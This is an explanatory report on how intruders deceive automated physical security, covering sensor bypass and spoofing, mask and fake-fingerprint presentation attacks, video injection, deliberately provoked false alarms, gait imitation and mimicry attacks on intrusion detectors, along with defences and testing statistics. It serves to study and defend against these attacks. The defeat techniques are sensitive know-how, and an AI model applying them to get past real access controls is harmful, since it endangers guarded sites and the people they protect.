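# Deceiving automated recognition to gain entry: attacks on sensor-based security, and the defences and their limits

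## How an automated guard decides who or what may pass

A physical security system detects people who try to enter without permission, delays them, and sends someone to stop them. Guards once did nearly all of the detecting by eye and ear, but sensors and software now do much of it. A camera on a fence sends images to a program that labels each moving shape as a person, a vehicle or an animal. A reader beside a door compares a face or a fingerprint with stored records and releases the lock if they match. The program that does the labelling or comparing is called the recogniser, and anyone who can make it give the wrong answer may be able to get in.

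Biometric door control is now common. Burt (2026), in *Alcatraz expands biometric access control feature set, customer base*, reported that the University of Kentucky, with more than 34,000 students, opens campus buildings by face authentication. Biometric Update's *Security, ruggedness key for reliable biometric physical access control tools* cites a forecast of about 913 million users of biometric door control by 2028. It also discusses tailgating, in which several people enter on one person's authentication, a problem that no recogniser solves by itself. The recogniser is only one part of an entry system, and the effect of its errors depends on how the other parts respond to them.

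### One approach, step by step

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the United States processes and stores uranium for its nuclear weapons. They defaced the wall of the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) traces the failure by following the intrusion through each stage of the security system.

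The sensors worked, and the guard force knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. The system failed at the next step, which was finding out what had caused them. The fixed camera that covered the spot had been out of service for about six months. An officer used a movable camera instead, against the rules, but missed the trespassers it showed at the fence. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the wall took it for maintenance work because, they told investigators, workers often turned up at night unannounced. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to the car and surrendered.

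Engineers write the chain as a product. Aragon, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, which tests protection for nuclear sites, give it as

P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(communication) × P(assessment).

Sensing succeeds when the sensor responds to the intruder, communication when the alarm reaches the people who must judge it, and assessment when they correctly identify its cause. Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have. If a guard ignores the alarm, the intruder has not been detected, however good the sensor is. Suppose sensing succeeds 95% of the time, communication 99% and assessment 50%. The site then detects 47% of intruders, and a perfect sensor would raise that only to about 50%. Y-12 was an extreme case of this problem. Two months before the break-in, an official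 review had found a high probability of detecting intruders there. The Inspector General did not dispute the finding but noted that the review had covered only the alarm system.

A more sensitive sensor is more likely to alarm when someone intrudes, but it also produces more nuisance alarms, meaning alarms set off by something other than an intruder. These wear down the attention needed to assess alarms correctly. Training slides in the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) therefore treat detection as a function of four things: the sensor's chance of alarming, the time that communication and assessment take, the chance of a correct assessment, and the rate of nuisance alarms.

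A recogniser can enter this chain in two places. At a fence, it usually sits between the sensor and the guard and filters out alarms caused by foxes and branches. If it labels an intruder as a fox, no alarm reaches the guard, who then has nothing to assess. At an unattended door, it replaces the guard and makes the assessment alone.

Detection still has to come early enough. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a Sandia National Laboratories training course, defines the critical detection point as the last point on an intruder's path at which the guards need less time to arrive than the intruder needs to finish. Detection after that point does not count towards stopping the intrusion. When crown jewels were stolen from the Louvre in October 2025, for example, control-room staff acknowledged the window alarm immediately and looked at the video, according to ASIS International,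 an association of security professionals. They called the police five minutes after the robbery began. It lasted nine minutes, and the police came too late.

A false alert can also lead to a police response after human reviewers have correctly cancelled it. In the same month, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert over a student who had been holding a bag of crisps. The East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* describes the district's procedure, in which trained staff review each alert and either validate it and notify the police or cancel it, after which nothing more should happen. The school's principal stated that they cancelled this one, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KVIA. Police officers still arrived, and The Baltimore Banner reported that they pointed guns at the student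 and handcuffed him.

### Scores and thresholds

A recogniser turns each sensor reading into a number, the score, and compares it with a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose the recogniser behind a fence camera scores every moving shape from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a person. An adult walking upright scores 0.95, a fox 0.10, a person crawling in the rain 0.45, and a large dog 0.50. With the threshold at 0.6, neither the crawling person nor the dog raises an alarm. If an operator lowers it to 0.4, both do. Because the dog scores higher than the crawling person, any threshold low enough to catch the person will also catch the dog.

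Moving the threshold reduces either missed intruders or false alarms but increases the other. Reducing both requires a change that pulls the scores of people and animals further apart, such as a better sensor or better training data.

Simple sensors with no learned model behave the same way. Aragon and colleagues point out that a more sensitive setting makes a sensor more likely to alarm on gusts of wind, rain or temperature changes. They give a typical upper limit for an outdoor sensor of three nuisance alarms a day, averaged over 30 days, and a typical perimeter sector length of 100 metres. With one sensor per sector, a three-kilometre fence could produce 90 nuisance alarms a day and still meet its requirements. They also advise testers to find the least sensitive setting at which a sensor still detects the required intruders, and to count nuisance alarms at that setting. Otherwise a seller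 could quote the detection rate from one setting and the nuisance alarm rate from another, even if no single setting achieves both.

A face reader at a door makes the same kind of comparison. It computes how similar the face at the camera is to an enrolled one, and the lock opens if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The reader rejects staff with new glasses if the threshold is too high, and admits strangers who look like staff if it is too low.

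### Four ways to deceive the chain

An intruder can try evasion, which means keeping the recogniser from detecting or identifying someone. The simplest form needs no trick against the recogniser, because no sensor sends it any data. *Louvre Jewel Heist*, by the security writer Schneier, reports that the gallery the thieves robbed had a single outdoor camera, which pointed away from the balcony that was the only way in from outside. Aragon and colleagues would class this as bypassing, or staying out of a sensor's reach, as distinct from spoofing, in which the intruder passes through the covered zone without triggering an alarm. Testers can map a sensor's reach cheaply, but finding out how someone might spoof it takes far more knowledge, time and money.

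Impersonation means trying to pass as a particular authorised person. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology found that masks printed with another person's face can mislead advanced biometric systems, according to *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl.

Whether an intruder needs to impersonate someone or only avoid being recognised depends on what the system does when it recognises nobody. A locked door stays locked, so a person who only hides their identity gains nothing and has to impersonate someone. A casino that checks visitors against a list of banned players lets everyone else in, so a banned player only needs to go unrecognised. For this reason, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) treat the two aims as separate tasks in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a test by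 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They add that anyone who successfully impersonates another person has also evaded recognition as themselves.

The third deception targets the conclusion drawn from recognition rather than recognition itself. The intruder is in plain view but looks harmless or compliant. The Louvre thieves wore high-visibility vests, which construction workers and emergency crews in Paris wear every day. One man interviewed for The Irish Times' *Plotting an art heist?* (2025) suggested that museum visitors may take men in such vests for workers and feel uncomfortable about challenging them. A camera could have correctly labelled every thief as a person without stopping the theft.

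An intruder can also provoke alarms until the guards stop believing them. In January 2012 someone repeatedly set off alarms at the National Gallery in Athens, and the guards switched off at least one of them. Thieves then came in through a balcony door and took a Picasso, a Mondrian and an Italian drawing (ABC News, *Picasso Works Stolen From Greece's Largest Art Museum*, 2012). They abandoned a fourth work when a guard responded to a sensor that was still on in an exhibition room. Smithsonian Magazine reported that police arrested a construction worker in 2021, who confessed and led them to the two paintings. Looking harmless and provoking alarms are both feints, actions meant to make a system or its guards draw the wrong conclusion.

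Only one of these four cases, the masks, deceived a recogniser. The others relied on a gap in camera coverage or on human judgement. A site that automates recognition keeps both weaknesses unless it deals with them separately.

### In front of the sensor and behind it

Using the masks is what biometric engineers call a presentation attack, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or altered trait to defeat the system's policy. Holding a printed photograph up to a camera is another example. The usual countermeasure is presentation attack detection, or liveness detection, which checks that the trait belongs to a real person who is present.

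In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false images or signals into the system behind it. The camera may be pointed at an empty room. In the talk *Injection attack*, Carta (2025), editor of the European test standard for such attacks, marks nine points where someone could tamper with a biometric system, from the sensor through the comparison to the stored records. Presentation attacks happen at the first point and injection attacks at the link just after it. A photograph on a screen loses quality when a camera films it, and the screen may leave traces that software can find, whereas injected video loses little or no quality and contains no screen to detect.

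eGospodarka.pl's *Czy można ukraść rysy twarzy?* (2026) describes a test at a London railway station in which a security analyst, with the operators' consent, intercepted the cameras' video and altered it before it reached the face recogniser. An attacker at a guarded site would first need access to the camera, the cable or the network. A site that owns and locks up all of these is better placed to prevent this than a bank that must accept pictures from customers' phones. However, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports a warning from European biometrics experts that injection scales, because an attacker who can push false data into a system once can repeat it in volume, while presentation attacks are mostly manual.

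Laboratories test defences against presentation attacks and injection attacks separately. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, and the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks, with an international counterpart planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). A good result in a presentation attack test is not evidence that a system resists injection attacks.

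### Two error rates, and how rare attacks distort them

Presentation attack detection has its own score and threshold, and so its own pair of errors. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks that the software accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. In the NIST test a higher score meant stronger suspicion, so for a threshold T

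APCER(T) = attacks scoring below T ÷ all attacks,

BPCER(T) = genuine presentations scoring T or more ÷ all genuine presentations.

Raising T rejects fewer honest users but lets more attacks through. For one type of attack, which NIST chose not to disclose, the best of 82 algorithms tested accepted 13% of attacks when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine images. To cut accepted attacks to 1%, it had to reject 20.7% of genuine images. Ngan and colleagues suggest that the first setting would better suit border gates, where there are many honest travellers and few frauds, and that the second would better suit access to bank accounts.

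As an example, that algorithm could control a staff entrance with a thousand genuine entries a day and one attack of this type a month. The attack figure is invented, but it is hardly low for most doors. The example also assumes, generously, that the laboratory rates hold at the door.

| Threshold | BPCER | APCER | Genuine entries rejected in 30 days | Attacks rejected in 30 days | Share of rejections that are attacks |
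|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient | 1% | 13% | 300 | 0.87 | about 0.3% |
| Strict | 20.7% | 1% | 6,210 | 0.99 | about 0.016% |

At the convenient setting, the reader rejects ten honest people a day and stops 87% of attacks. With one attack a month, that is an average of 0.87 attacks among roughly 301 monthly rejections, or about 0.3% (0.87 ÷ 300.87). A guard who waves through everyone the reader rejects will therefore be right more than 99% of the time, but will let in every attacker it caught.

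The strict setting is worse in this respect. It stops one more attack about every eight months but adds 5,910 false rejections every month. Even with a hypothetical algorithm that had a tenth of the false rejections and the same 87% catch rate, about 97% of rejections would be false. This is because attacks are rare, and the choice of threshold doesn't affect how often they occur.

Allowing a second try makes false rejections less of a problem for honest users, but it also helps the attacker. If attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, three attempts would succeed about 34% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a bad mask or poor lighting carries over from one try to the next, so the true effect could be much smaller. A site still has to decide how many tries to allow and what the guard does after the last one.

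### What thirty detections out of thirty prove

Figures such as "90% probability of detection" for sensors at high-security sites usually come from a short series of trials. A tester walks across the covered zone 30 times, and the sensor has to respond every time. Even this perfect score supports a claim of only about 90%, not near-perfect detection.

The reasoning is short. If the sensor's true chance of detecting the walker is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of 30 detections in a row is p³⁰. A sensor with p = 0.9 would manage this about 4% of the time, so a perfect run does not rule out by much a sensor that misses one walker in ten. By convention testers report the value of p at which a perfect run would have a probability of just 5%:

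p³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905.

If a sensor detects all 30 test crossings, testers can state with 95% confidence that it detects at least about 90% of such crossings. One miss in the 30 lowers that figure to 85%. In course notes, Sandia National Laboratories (2015) explained that the sensor may well be better than 90%, but nobody has tested it enough to show this. Supporting a figure of 99% would take 299 trials without a miss.

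The same arithmetic applies to face tests. Ngan and colleagues list one algorithm that accepted none of 207 images of silicone masks, with an uncertainty of plus or minus zero. The uncertainty is zero because their method resamples the observed results, which contained no errors. By this arithmetic, the true error rate could still be up to about 1.4%, and higher if many of the images show the same few masks.

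All of this concerns chance, but an intruder is not chosen at random from the people who took part in the test. Aragon and colleagues require separate series of 30 trials each for walking, slow walking and crawling, because how well a sensor detects one is a poor guide to how well it detects another. A sensor might detect 99% of walkers but only 20% of people who use a particular trick. It would have about a 74% chance of detecting the walker in all 30 walking trials. Thousands more walking trials would measure the 99% more precisely but would not reveal the 20%, which is the number that matters once an intruder has learned the trick. The Sandia training course therefore rates a whole site by its weakest path, on the assumption that an adversary may choose it.

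Testers should therefore report a detection figure with the type of intruder it applies to. Sandia National Laboratories' outline *Performance Tests of Physical Security Technologies* (2010) includes among the variables to record the type of intruder, the speed, the weather, and whether the intruder knows everything, something or nothing about the system. The intruder's knowledge is easy to leave out and hard to test. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, will look for whatever the trials omitted. Aragon and colleagues accept that testers can prove that a weakness exists but never that there are none. For high-security uses, they recommend spending about a tenth of a component's testing budget on deliberate attempts to defeat it, which also limits a search that could otherwise continue indefinitely.

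## Up to the 1990s: Alarm sensors at the fence and the use of false alarms

Before software could identify what a camera filmed, alarm systems detected intruders by the physical disturbance they caused. The *Perimeter Security Sensor Technologies Handbook* (1998), a US government guide for military, police and prison security staff, says that virtually all intrusion sensors monitor something and signal when it departs from its normal level by more than a preset amount. Types of sensor differ in what they monitor.

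A passive infrared sensor measures the heat radiation arriving from its field of view, without emitting a signal of its own, and raises an alarm when that radiation changes, for example when a warm person walks across a cooler background. A microwave perimeter sensor usually has a transmitter at one end of a straight strip of ground and a receiver at the other. The receiver picks up the direct beam plus reflections from the ground and nearby objects, and anyone who enters the strip changes the combined signal. Fence vibration sensors are switches or cables fixed to the fence that respond when someone shakes it by climbing or cutting. A video motion detector detects changes in a chosen part of a camera's picture.

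Things other than people also cause such changes. According to a columnist in the trade magazine SDM, badly aimed microwave detectors caused thousands of false burglar alarms around Atlanta in the early 1980s because the beam went through the back wall of the building and bounced off passing lorries. Graham and Workhoven (1987) wrote in *The Evolution of Interior Intrusion Detection Technology at Sandia National Laboratories* that an alarm system should respond only to intruders, but that its sensors cannot distinguish harmless stimuli from harmful ones.

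Engineers added crude filters. Williams (1978), in *Intrusion Detection Sensors*, described a fence cable whose processor checked the frequency, strength and duration of each vibration to tell climbing from wind. The US Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Physical Protection Systems* (1992) that the size or speed of a moving object on video could sometimes distinguish a person from a bird. These filters were an early form of automated recognition, but they applied rules written by engineers to only a few measurements.

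### Going round the zone or through it

Every sensor covers some region of space and responds there to some kind of change, so an intruder can either bypass it or spoof it. Bypassing a sensor means staying outside the region it covers. A fence vibration sensor, for example, covers only the fence, so someone can bypass it by getting to the other side without touching the fence. An intruder who spoofs a sensor enters the region it covers but causes no change large enough, or of the right kind, to set off the alarm.

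If an intruder can bypass a sensor through a gap in its coverage, the designer can move the sensor or cover the gap with another one. Spoofing exploits the measurement itself, so a second sensor of the same type in the same place may fail in the same way.

The edge of a sensor's detection zone is hard to define. Williams reported laboratory tests in which people moved through the field of an indoor motion sensor in ten directions while testers marked where it detected them. The area in which the sensor detected movement in every direction was always smaller than the area mapped with movement straight towards or away from it, and in a few cases many times smaller. Some sensors' performance also varied by a factor of three between −18°C and 49°C. A sensor could therefore miss some people on some nights, even at spots inside the zone on its maker's diagram. Sandia's engineers built a motor-driven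 mannequin, and later a computer-controlled simulator, partly because human testers differ in size, shape and body motion and cannot repeat a movement exactly.

### Why defeat methods stay out of print

Williams and the 1998 handbook both list vulnerability to defeat, probability of detection and false alarm rate as factors a buyer must weigh, but makers and testers say much less about the first than about the other two. Sandia National Laboratories told trainees that defeat techniques "are not generally published", although designers need to know them to design against them. Aragon and colleagues explain that the US authorities often classify serious vulnerabilities so that adversaries cannot use them. Outside government, a consultant on the film *Sneakers* recalled in Security Magazine that he had deliberately put subtle technical errors into the script to avoid making "a training film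 for criminals".

Secrecy is easier to justify for fence sensors than for most software. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a site that learns of a flaw in its buried cables may have to dig them up, and until it does, every reader of the publication knows about the flaw. However, secrecy also means that buyers who are not cleared testers cannot check sellers' claims, and they may take the lack of published attacks as evidence that a sensor has no weaknesses.

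Practice was looser than the principle. Williams's survey, which Sandia released without restriction, had a column for typical defeat methods, and the 1998 handbook, also approved for public release, had a short entry on them for each of 28 technologies. Prison officials choosing between sensors need to know roughly what each one cannot do. Both documents gave them that information, but also made it available to intruders.

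Sites also used concealment and deception to keep their own sensor layouts secret. *Vulnerability of Sensors*, from the US Forest Service's Missoula Technology and Development Center, advises hiding some sensors, disabling the small lights that show when a sensor has detected something, and perhaps installing empty dummy housings. These measures are meant to stop an observer from working out what the system covers.

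### Alarms that guards stop answering

An attacker must know how a sensor measures to spoof it, but needs to know much less to provoke it, because the sensor only has to work as intended. Williams warned designers against turning up the sensitivity and tolerating the extra alarms, since this is acceptable only while guards still treat each alarm as credible. Once they ignore the system or switch it off, the real probability of detection "goes to zero". The Office of Technology Assessment considered switching off the worse outcome, because it leaves a gap in the system. Attackers who provoke false alarms aim for this result, as happened at the National Gallery in Athens. To the guards, a sensor that someone keeps provoking looks much like a faulty one, and people commonly switch off faulty equipment.

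Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) measured it in the laboratory with 138 students at the University of Central Florida, who worked on demanding tasks while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, and the other 10% or so answered all or none. Matching is a poor policy for a guard, because someone who answers one alarm in four, and cannot tell which ones are real, will miss three-quarters of the real ones.

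Other results suggest that response drops suddenly, not gradually. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when 39% or more of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were. Manzey and colleagues ran four further experiments, with 256 participants in all and a wider range of conditions.

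In the first, 56 students played operators in a simulated chemical plant. While doing mental arithmetic, they had to decide whether to act on each alarm from a system that flagged containers of faulty product. In every group, the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and, wrongly, 40% of sound ones. Only the frequency of faults differed between the five groups, but, as with rare attacks at a door, this alone changed how likely an alarm was to be true. When about 5% of containers were faulty, 10% of alarms were true, compared with 90% when about 82% were faulty. The students practised with feedback and then learned the actual figures, so they knew how far to trust the system.

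By the second half of the experiment, students in the groups where 70% or 90% of alarms were true acted on nearly every alarm. Students in the group where 10% were true acted on about 16%. If guards behaved like this last group, a fence system that sensed 95% of intruders and transmitted 99% of the resulting alarms would detect about 15% of intruders (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.16), even if the guards correctly judged every alarm they answered.

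Individual responses varied widely around the averages. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some of them, and three answered practically all. Site managers therefore cannot predict from such an average how a particular guard will behave.

Those who ignored the alarms had good reason to. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy whenever fewer than half were true. At a guarded site, missing an intruder can be far more costly than checking an alarm. If checking costs c and missing an intruder costs L, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds c/L. Where a missed intruder costs 10,000 times as much as a walk to the fence, guards should check even if only one alarm in 5,000 is real. They may still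 ignore alarms, because they have to do the walking while the site bears most of the loss from a missed intruder.

### Where the effect was weaker

When only 10% of alarms were true, some students kept answering, although Manzey and colleagues had expected students to ignore every alarm. Those who answered only some alarms also tended to answer more than matching would predict. For example, they answered 66% when half of the alarms were true.

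The second experiment produced a much larger change. Students could check an alarm against other data before deciding, though this took time from their other work, and the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically. It stayed small in the third experiment, which made checking more laborious, but the fourth experiment increased the overall workload by adding another task, and this did affect the result. People who can easily find out whether an alarm is real will often do so, even when most alarms are false, provided they are not too busy.

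Explaining false alarms also helps, at least with public warnings of hazards. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie (2023) concludes that a single false alarm does not usually reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened. Repeated false alarms can reduce the response, although information afterwards can make people more willing to accept them.

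None of these experiments measured the feint directly. The students in the chemical plant experiment faced false alarms in random order at a steady, known rate, and no one chose when the real alarm would come. An intruder can provoke alarms for an hour and then enter when the guards' trust is lowest. Real alarm rates are also far outside the range of the experiments. A three-kilometre fence with 90 nuisance alarms a day, which is within typical limits, and one real intrusion in ten years produces about 330,000 false alarms for each true one. The laboratory results make it likely that provoked alarms reduce response, but they cannot show by how much at a real fence.

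### Protecting the wires and overlapping the sensors

An intruder might also attack the equipment itself rather than try to deceive it. The usual defence was a tamper alarm, a separate signal that tells the control room when someone interferes with a sensor or its housing. The 1998 handbook describes using either two extra wires or a small network of resistors that lets one pair of wires carry both intrusion and tamper alarms. The hardware is cheap, but someone has to assess every tamper alarm as well.

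The cable between sensor and control room needs its own protection. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an intruder might alter a signal line to silence a sensor, hide its output or feed in false information. Feeding in false information would now be called an injection attack, and the warning came decades before fake video became a concern. Line supervision counters this by keeping a known signal on the wire and raising an alarm if that signal changes. It also detects ageing cables and loose connections, so it is useful even at sites that are never attacked.

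The protection that a monitoring signal gives an alarm line depends on how hard the signal is to imitate. An intruder may be able to replace a steady direct current with another source. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later advised the nuclear sites it licenses against using direct current for this reason. The NRC's *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (2011) recommends encryption or a changing exchange of signals that does not repeat within six months, wherever a line crosses ground that the site does not control. Both methods require more complex equipment at each end of the line.

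Designers overlapped sensor zones to counter bypassing. In the classic layout, two eight-foot fences stand about 30 feet apart on cleared, level ground. The outer fence has a disturbance sensor, and one or two other types of sensor with overlapping zones are placed between the fences. The Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of such a perimeter, including cameras and lights, at about $1,000 per foot, or nearly $10 million for three kilometres.

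Using sensors that rely on different physics made spoofing harder, and it also helped with weather. Wind that shakes a fence need not disturb a heat sensor. Williams thought such combinations necessary because no single sensor could reliably detect all intruders and still keep false alarms acceptably low. The benefit depends on how the site combines the signals. Suppose two sensors each detect 90% of intruders, and their misses are independent. If either one can raise the alarm, the pair detects 99%, but the guards receive the nuisance alarms of both. If both must respond, most nuisance alarms disappear, but detection falls to 81%, and an intruder needs to defeat only one of the two. The 1998 handbook gives the same warning about requiring agreement, without the numbers. (Later systems use more elaborate rules to combine sensors.)

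For building interiors, Graham and Workhoven recommended three layers: sensors on the doors and walls, motion sensors in the rooms, and a sensor at or near the protected object. An intruder would have to defeat three technologies one after another.

### A person at the screen

However the signals were combined, someone had to find out what had caused the alarm. Closed-circuit television let one person do this for several places from a single room, at a time when a guard post staffed around the clock cost about $185,000 a year. The screens often stayed blank until a sensor went off, and some sites had recorders that immediately replayed the moment of the alarm. According to the 1998 handbook, buying and installing the systems for assessing and reporting alarms normally cost more than the sensors.

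In the terms of Manzey's experiments, the camera gave guards a quick way to check an alarm. This made it the main protection against cry-wolf behaviour as well as a tool for assessment. *Introduction to Interior and Exterior Sensors* (Bishop, 2008), a set of Sandia training slides, therefore allows a higher nuisance alarm rate where cameras cover the zone. The protection fails when the camera is broken, as at Y-12, or when the operator is too busy.

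Few people expected machines to assess alarms soon. Graham and Workhoven hoped that expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, might one day help diagnose them. In 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of several face recognition prototypes but none on sale. Designers could therefore treat deception as two separate problems. To avoid an alarm, an intruder had to defeat several sensors that worked on different physical principles, and if one responded, a person would look at the picture and recognise an intruder.

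## 2000 to 2012: Fake fingerprints, copied walks and the theory of imitation

A fingerprint reader on an unattended door replaces the guard watching a screen, so an intruder only has to present a matching fingerprint. Makers of these readers had rarely published tests of whether an intruder could do that.

### Artificial fingers and the first checks for life

In *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*, Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) tested 11 fingerprint readers with artificial fingers, each carrying a real person's ridge pattern. Some readers were optical, detecting ridges by reflected light, and the others were capacitive, detecting them electrically. All 11 accepted the copies at what the researchers called "extremely high rates". Some of the copies could be made without help from the finger's owner.

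The result contradicted the belief that a matching fingerprint proves its owner is present. Down To Earth's *Fallible Detective* (2002) reported that five people had carried out hundreds of trials, and that the findings could undermine "extravagant claims" made for biometrics. The group was small, and a laboratory has no receptionist who might notice something odd about a visitor's hand, so the acceptance rates may not apply to a particular door. But even a few dozen successes would refute the claim that copies do not work.

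Vance Bjorn, chief technology officer of the reader maker Digital Persona, said in an article archived by Information Security News that little in the study surprised him except the suggestion that the attack was easy. He called the process fairly elaborate and said that makers could take many countermeasures. But Matsumoto and colleagues had found such countermeasures only in patents, and makers usually did not say whether their products included them, so buyers could not tell which readers were protected.

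In a follow-up experiment, described in *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers*, Matsumoto found that the same readers also accepted a second kind of artificial finger at extremely high rates, except for two optical readers that seemed to check colour. Those two had accepted the first kind, which illustrates that a check on one property stops only the copies that get that property wrong.

Patents called such checks "live and well" detection. They add a measurement that the ridge pattern does not provide, such as whether the object has the colour, temperature or pulse of a living finger. In the following years researchers also looked for perspiration, which changes the image of a live finger within a few seconds. But living fingers vary, since some are cold and others dry, and a reader that tolerates the whole range found among honest users will also tolerate any copy that falls within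 that range. (Current checks on faces combine several cues, including texture and depth, according to the University of Reading's *Spotting the Impostor*.)

Matsumoto wanted makers to test their fingerprint readers against artificial fingers and publish the results, whereas the fence-sensor industry kept quiet about ways to defeat its sensors. The case for publication was stronger for fingerprint readers because anyone could buy one and experiment at home, so secrecy hid less from attackers than from customers. Customers also had more to lose because, as Matsumoto pointed out, people can change a stolen password but not a fingerprint.

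### Copying another person's walk

Someone who wants to copy a fingerprint can take as long as necessary and discard failed copies. Copying behaviour looked harder, because the attacker has to perform it in front of the sensor. Gait, the way a person walks, was attractive for recognition because a camera can record it from a distance and nobody has to stop or touch anything.

In *Performance and Security Analysis of Gait-based User Authentication*, Gafurov (2008) studied whether people could imitate each other's gait. In the main experiments, participants wore a small motion sensor on the belt near the right hip. Software combined its readings into one signal, divided the signal into walking cycles, adjusted the cycles to the same length and averaged them. It then compared the average cycle with the one stored for the person the walker claimed to be.

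Gafurov collected 760 gait recordings from 100 people. The system's equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected, was 13%. In an earlier study with 22 people it was about 16%. The fingerprint systems that Gafurov lists for comparison had rates of about 1% to 4%. Gait was therefore too weak to control a door alone, and Gafurov proposed it as a supplement to stronger checks.

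Participants also tried to walk like someone else, with limited time to study that person and a limited number of attempts. The imitation did not necessarily improve their chances of acceptance.

An attack that required no imitation was more successful. Gafurov compared each impostor's normal walk only with that of the enrolled person who walked most like them, and concluded that an attacker who knew their closest match could be a serious threat. The average error rate doesn't show how much this knowledge helps. A system that accepts 13% of impostor attempts might give each stranger a 13% chance of passing as any employee, or it might nearly always accept each stranger as 13 employees out of 100 and never as the other 87. The closer the system is to the second case, the more an attacker gains by choosing the right employee.

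Even knowing only the target's gender, which an attacker can often learn from a name, helped. In the same group of 70 men and 30 women, the system accepted impostors significantly more often when they claimed to be someone of their own gender.

When Gafurov compared the imitators' copied walks with their own normal walks, the system often failed to recognise the imitators. It was much easier for people to stop walking like themselves than to walk like a particular other person. A gait system that looks for banned visitors is therefore easier to deceive than one that admits only enrolled staff.

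Gafurov describes a 2007 experiment by Stang and Snekkenes in which 13 volunteers tried to imitate five recorded walks, with 15 attempts at each. After an attempt they saw graphs of the motion and a score for how well it matched. The results suggested that training can improve imitation. However, all five walks came from one person, four were deliberately abnormal, and an intruder at a real site would rarely see the score. Gafurov left open whether extensive training would work, and whether some people are especially easy to imitate or good at imitating others.

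Cameras record the outline of the body as well as its movement, which gives an attacker more to copy. *Can gait biometrics be spoofed?* (2012) was the first study of such attacks on video-based gait recognition. *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks* (Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2013) extended its analysis and tested a defence. The attack data came from 22 people who walked through a recording tunnel at the University of Southampton, both in their own clothes and in identical white overalls. Nobody tried to copy anyone's movements, so the experiment tested only the effects of clothing and build.

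Without any deception, the recogniser had an equal error rate of 4% on a separate set of 113 people. When the 22 participants all wore overalls, the rate rose to 28%. At a threshold that rejected 10% of genuine walks, Hadid and colleagues found that 60% of attempts in matching clothes succeeded. When they compared each person only with the participant of the most similar build, the figure rose to 80%. Choosing a target of similar build without matching the clothes was less effective than matching the clothes alone.

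The overalls may exaggerate the danger, because loose clothing can hide differences in build that a fitted uniform would show. The baseline also came from different people, so clothing may not explain the whole increase. Still, staff at hospitals, banks and research laboratories often dress alike, as Hadid and colleagues noted, and an intruder there would need similar clothes anyway to avoid human guards' attention.

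Their defence divided the image of the body into ten horizontal bands and analysed each one separately, so that changes caused by clothing in one band did not affect the analysis of the others. It also compared walks using a simpler method that was less likely to overfit its training data. With 10% of genuine walks still rejected, the success rate of attacks in matching clothes fell from 60% to 15%, and that of attacks that also used a similar target fell from 80% to 20%. The recogniser became slightly less accurate when nobody was attacking it. The participants had not designed their appearance to defeat the new method, so these figures do not apply to an adaptive attacker.

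The two lines of research tested different things, since a sensor worn on the belt does not register clothing. But in both, attackers improved their chances by choosing someone they already resembled. Tests of how well a recogniser resists impersonation should therefore include the most similar pairs of people as well as random ones.

### Staying within what the system considers normal

Some systems learn what usually happens and raise an alarm at anything else. An intruder may get past such a system by behaving in a way it has learned to accept, without resembling a particular person.

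Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, analysed this problem for software that detects break-ins on computers. They compared such software to a burglar alarm. The type they studied monitors the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. During a learning period, it records which short sequences of requests occur in normal use. Afterwards, it flags unfamiliar sequences as possible attacks.

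A mimicry attack achieves the attacker's goal using only behaviour that the detector accepts. Let A be the set of all behaviour that raises no alarm, and M the set of all behaviour that achieves the goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅.

Under this definition, testers can't rely on past attacks alone. Earlier attackers had no reason to stay inside A, so a detector may catch every attack tried so far and still be open to mimicry. Wagner and Soto assumed that a new attacker would know how the detector works and roughly what it classifies as normal.

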